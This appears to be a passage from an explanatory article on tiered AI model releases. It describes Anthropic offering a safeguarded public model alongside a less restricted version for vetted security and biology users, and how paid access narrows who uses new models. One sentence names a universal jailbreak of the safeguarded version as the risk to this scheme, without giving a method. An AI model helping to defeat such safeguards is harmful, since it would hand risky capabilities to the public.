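| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody, as OpenAI cancelled the launch | Unreleased |
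| Gemini 4 Argon, September | A restricted group | On general sale since 13 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Outside testers, before launch | Public since 17 November |

Anthropic now regularly releases one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Security teams and biologists can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos. The company therefore now decides which abilities each group of users can reach, rather than whether to release the model at all. This approach depends on the safeguards holding, because a universal jailbreak for Fable would give the public something close to Mythos.

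Public releases are also less open than in 2022, when anyone could use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to subscribers and pay-per-use customers, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra more widely to paying ChatGPT users and programmers, and Google requires consumers to have a subscription to use Argon. Paying customers are a narrower group than visitors to a free page, with more professionals and probably fewer children and pranksters, so a company that studies their conversations will learn less about how everyone else would use the model.
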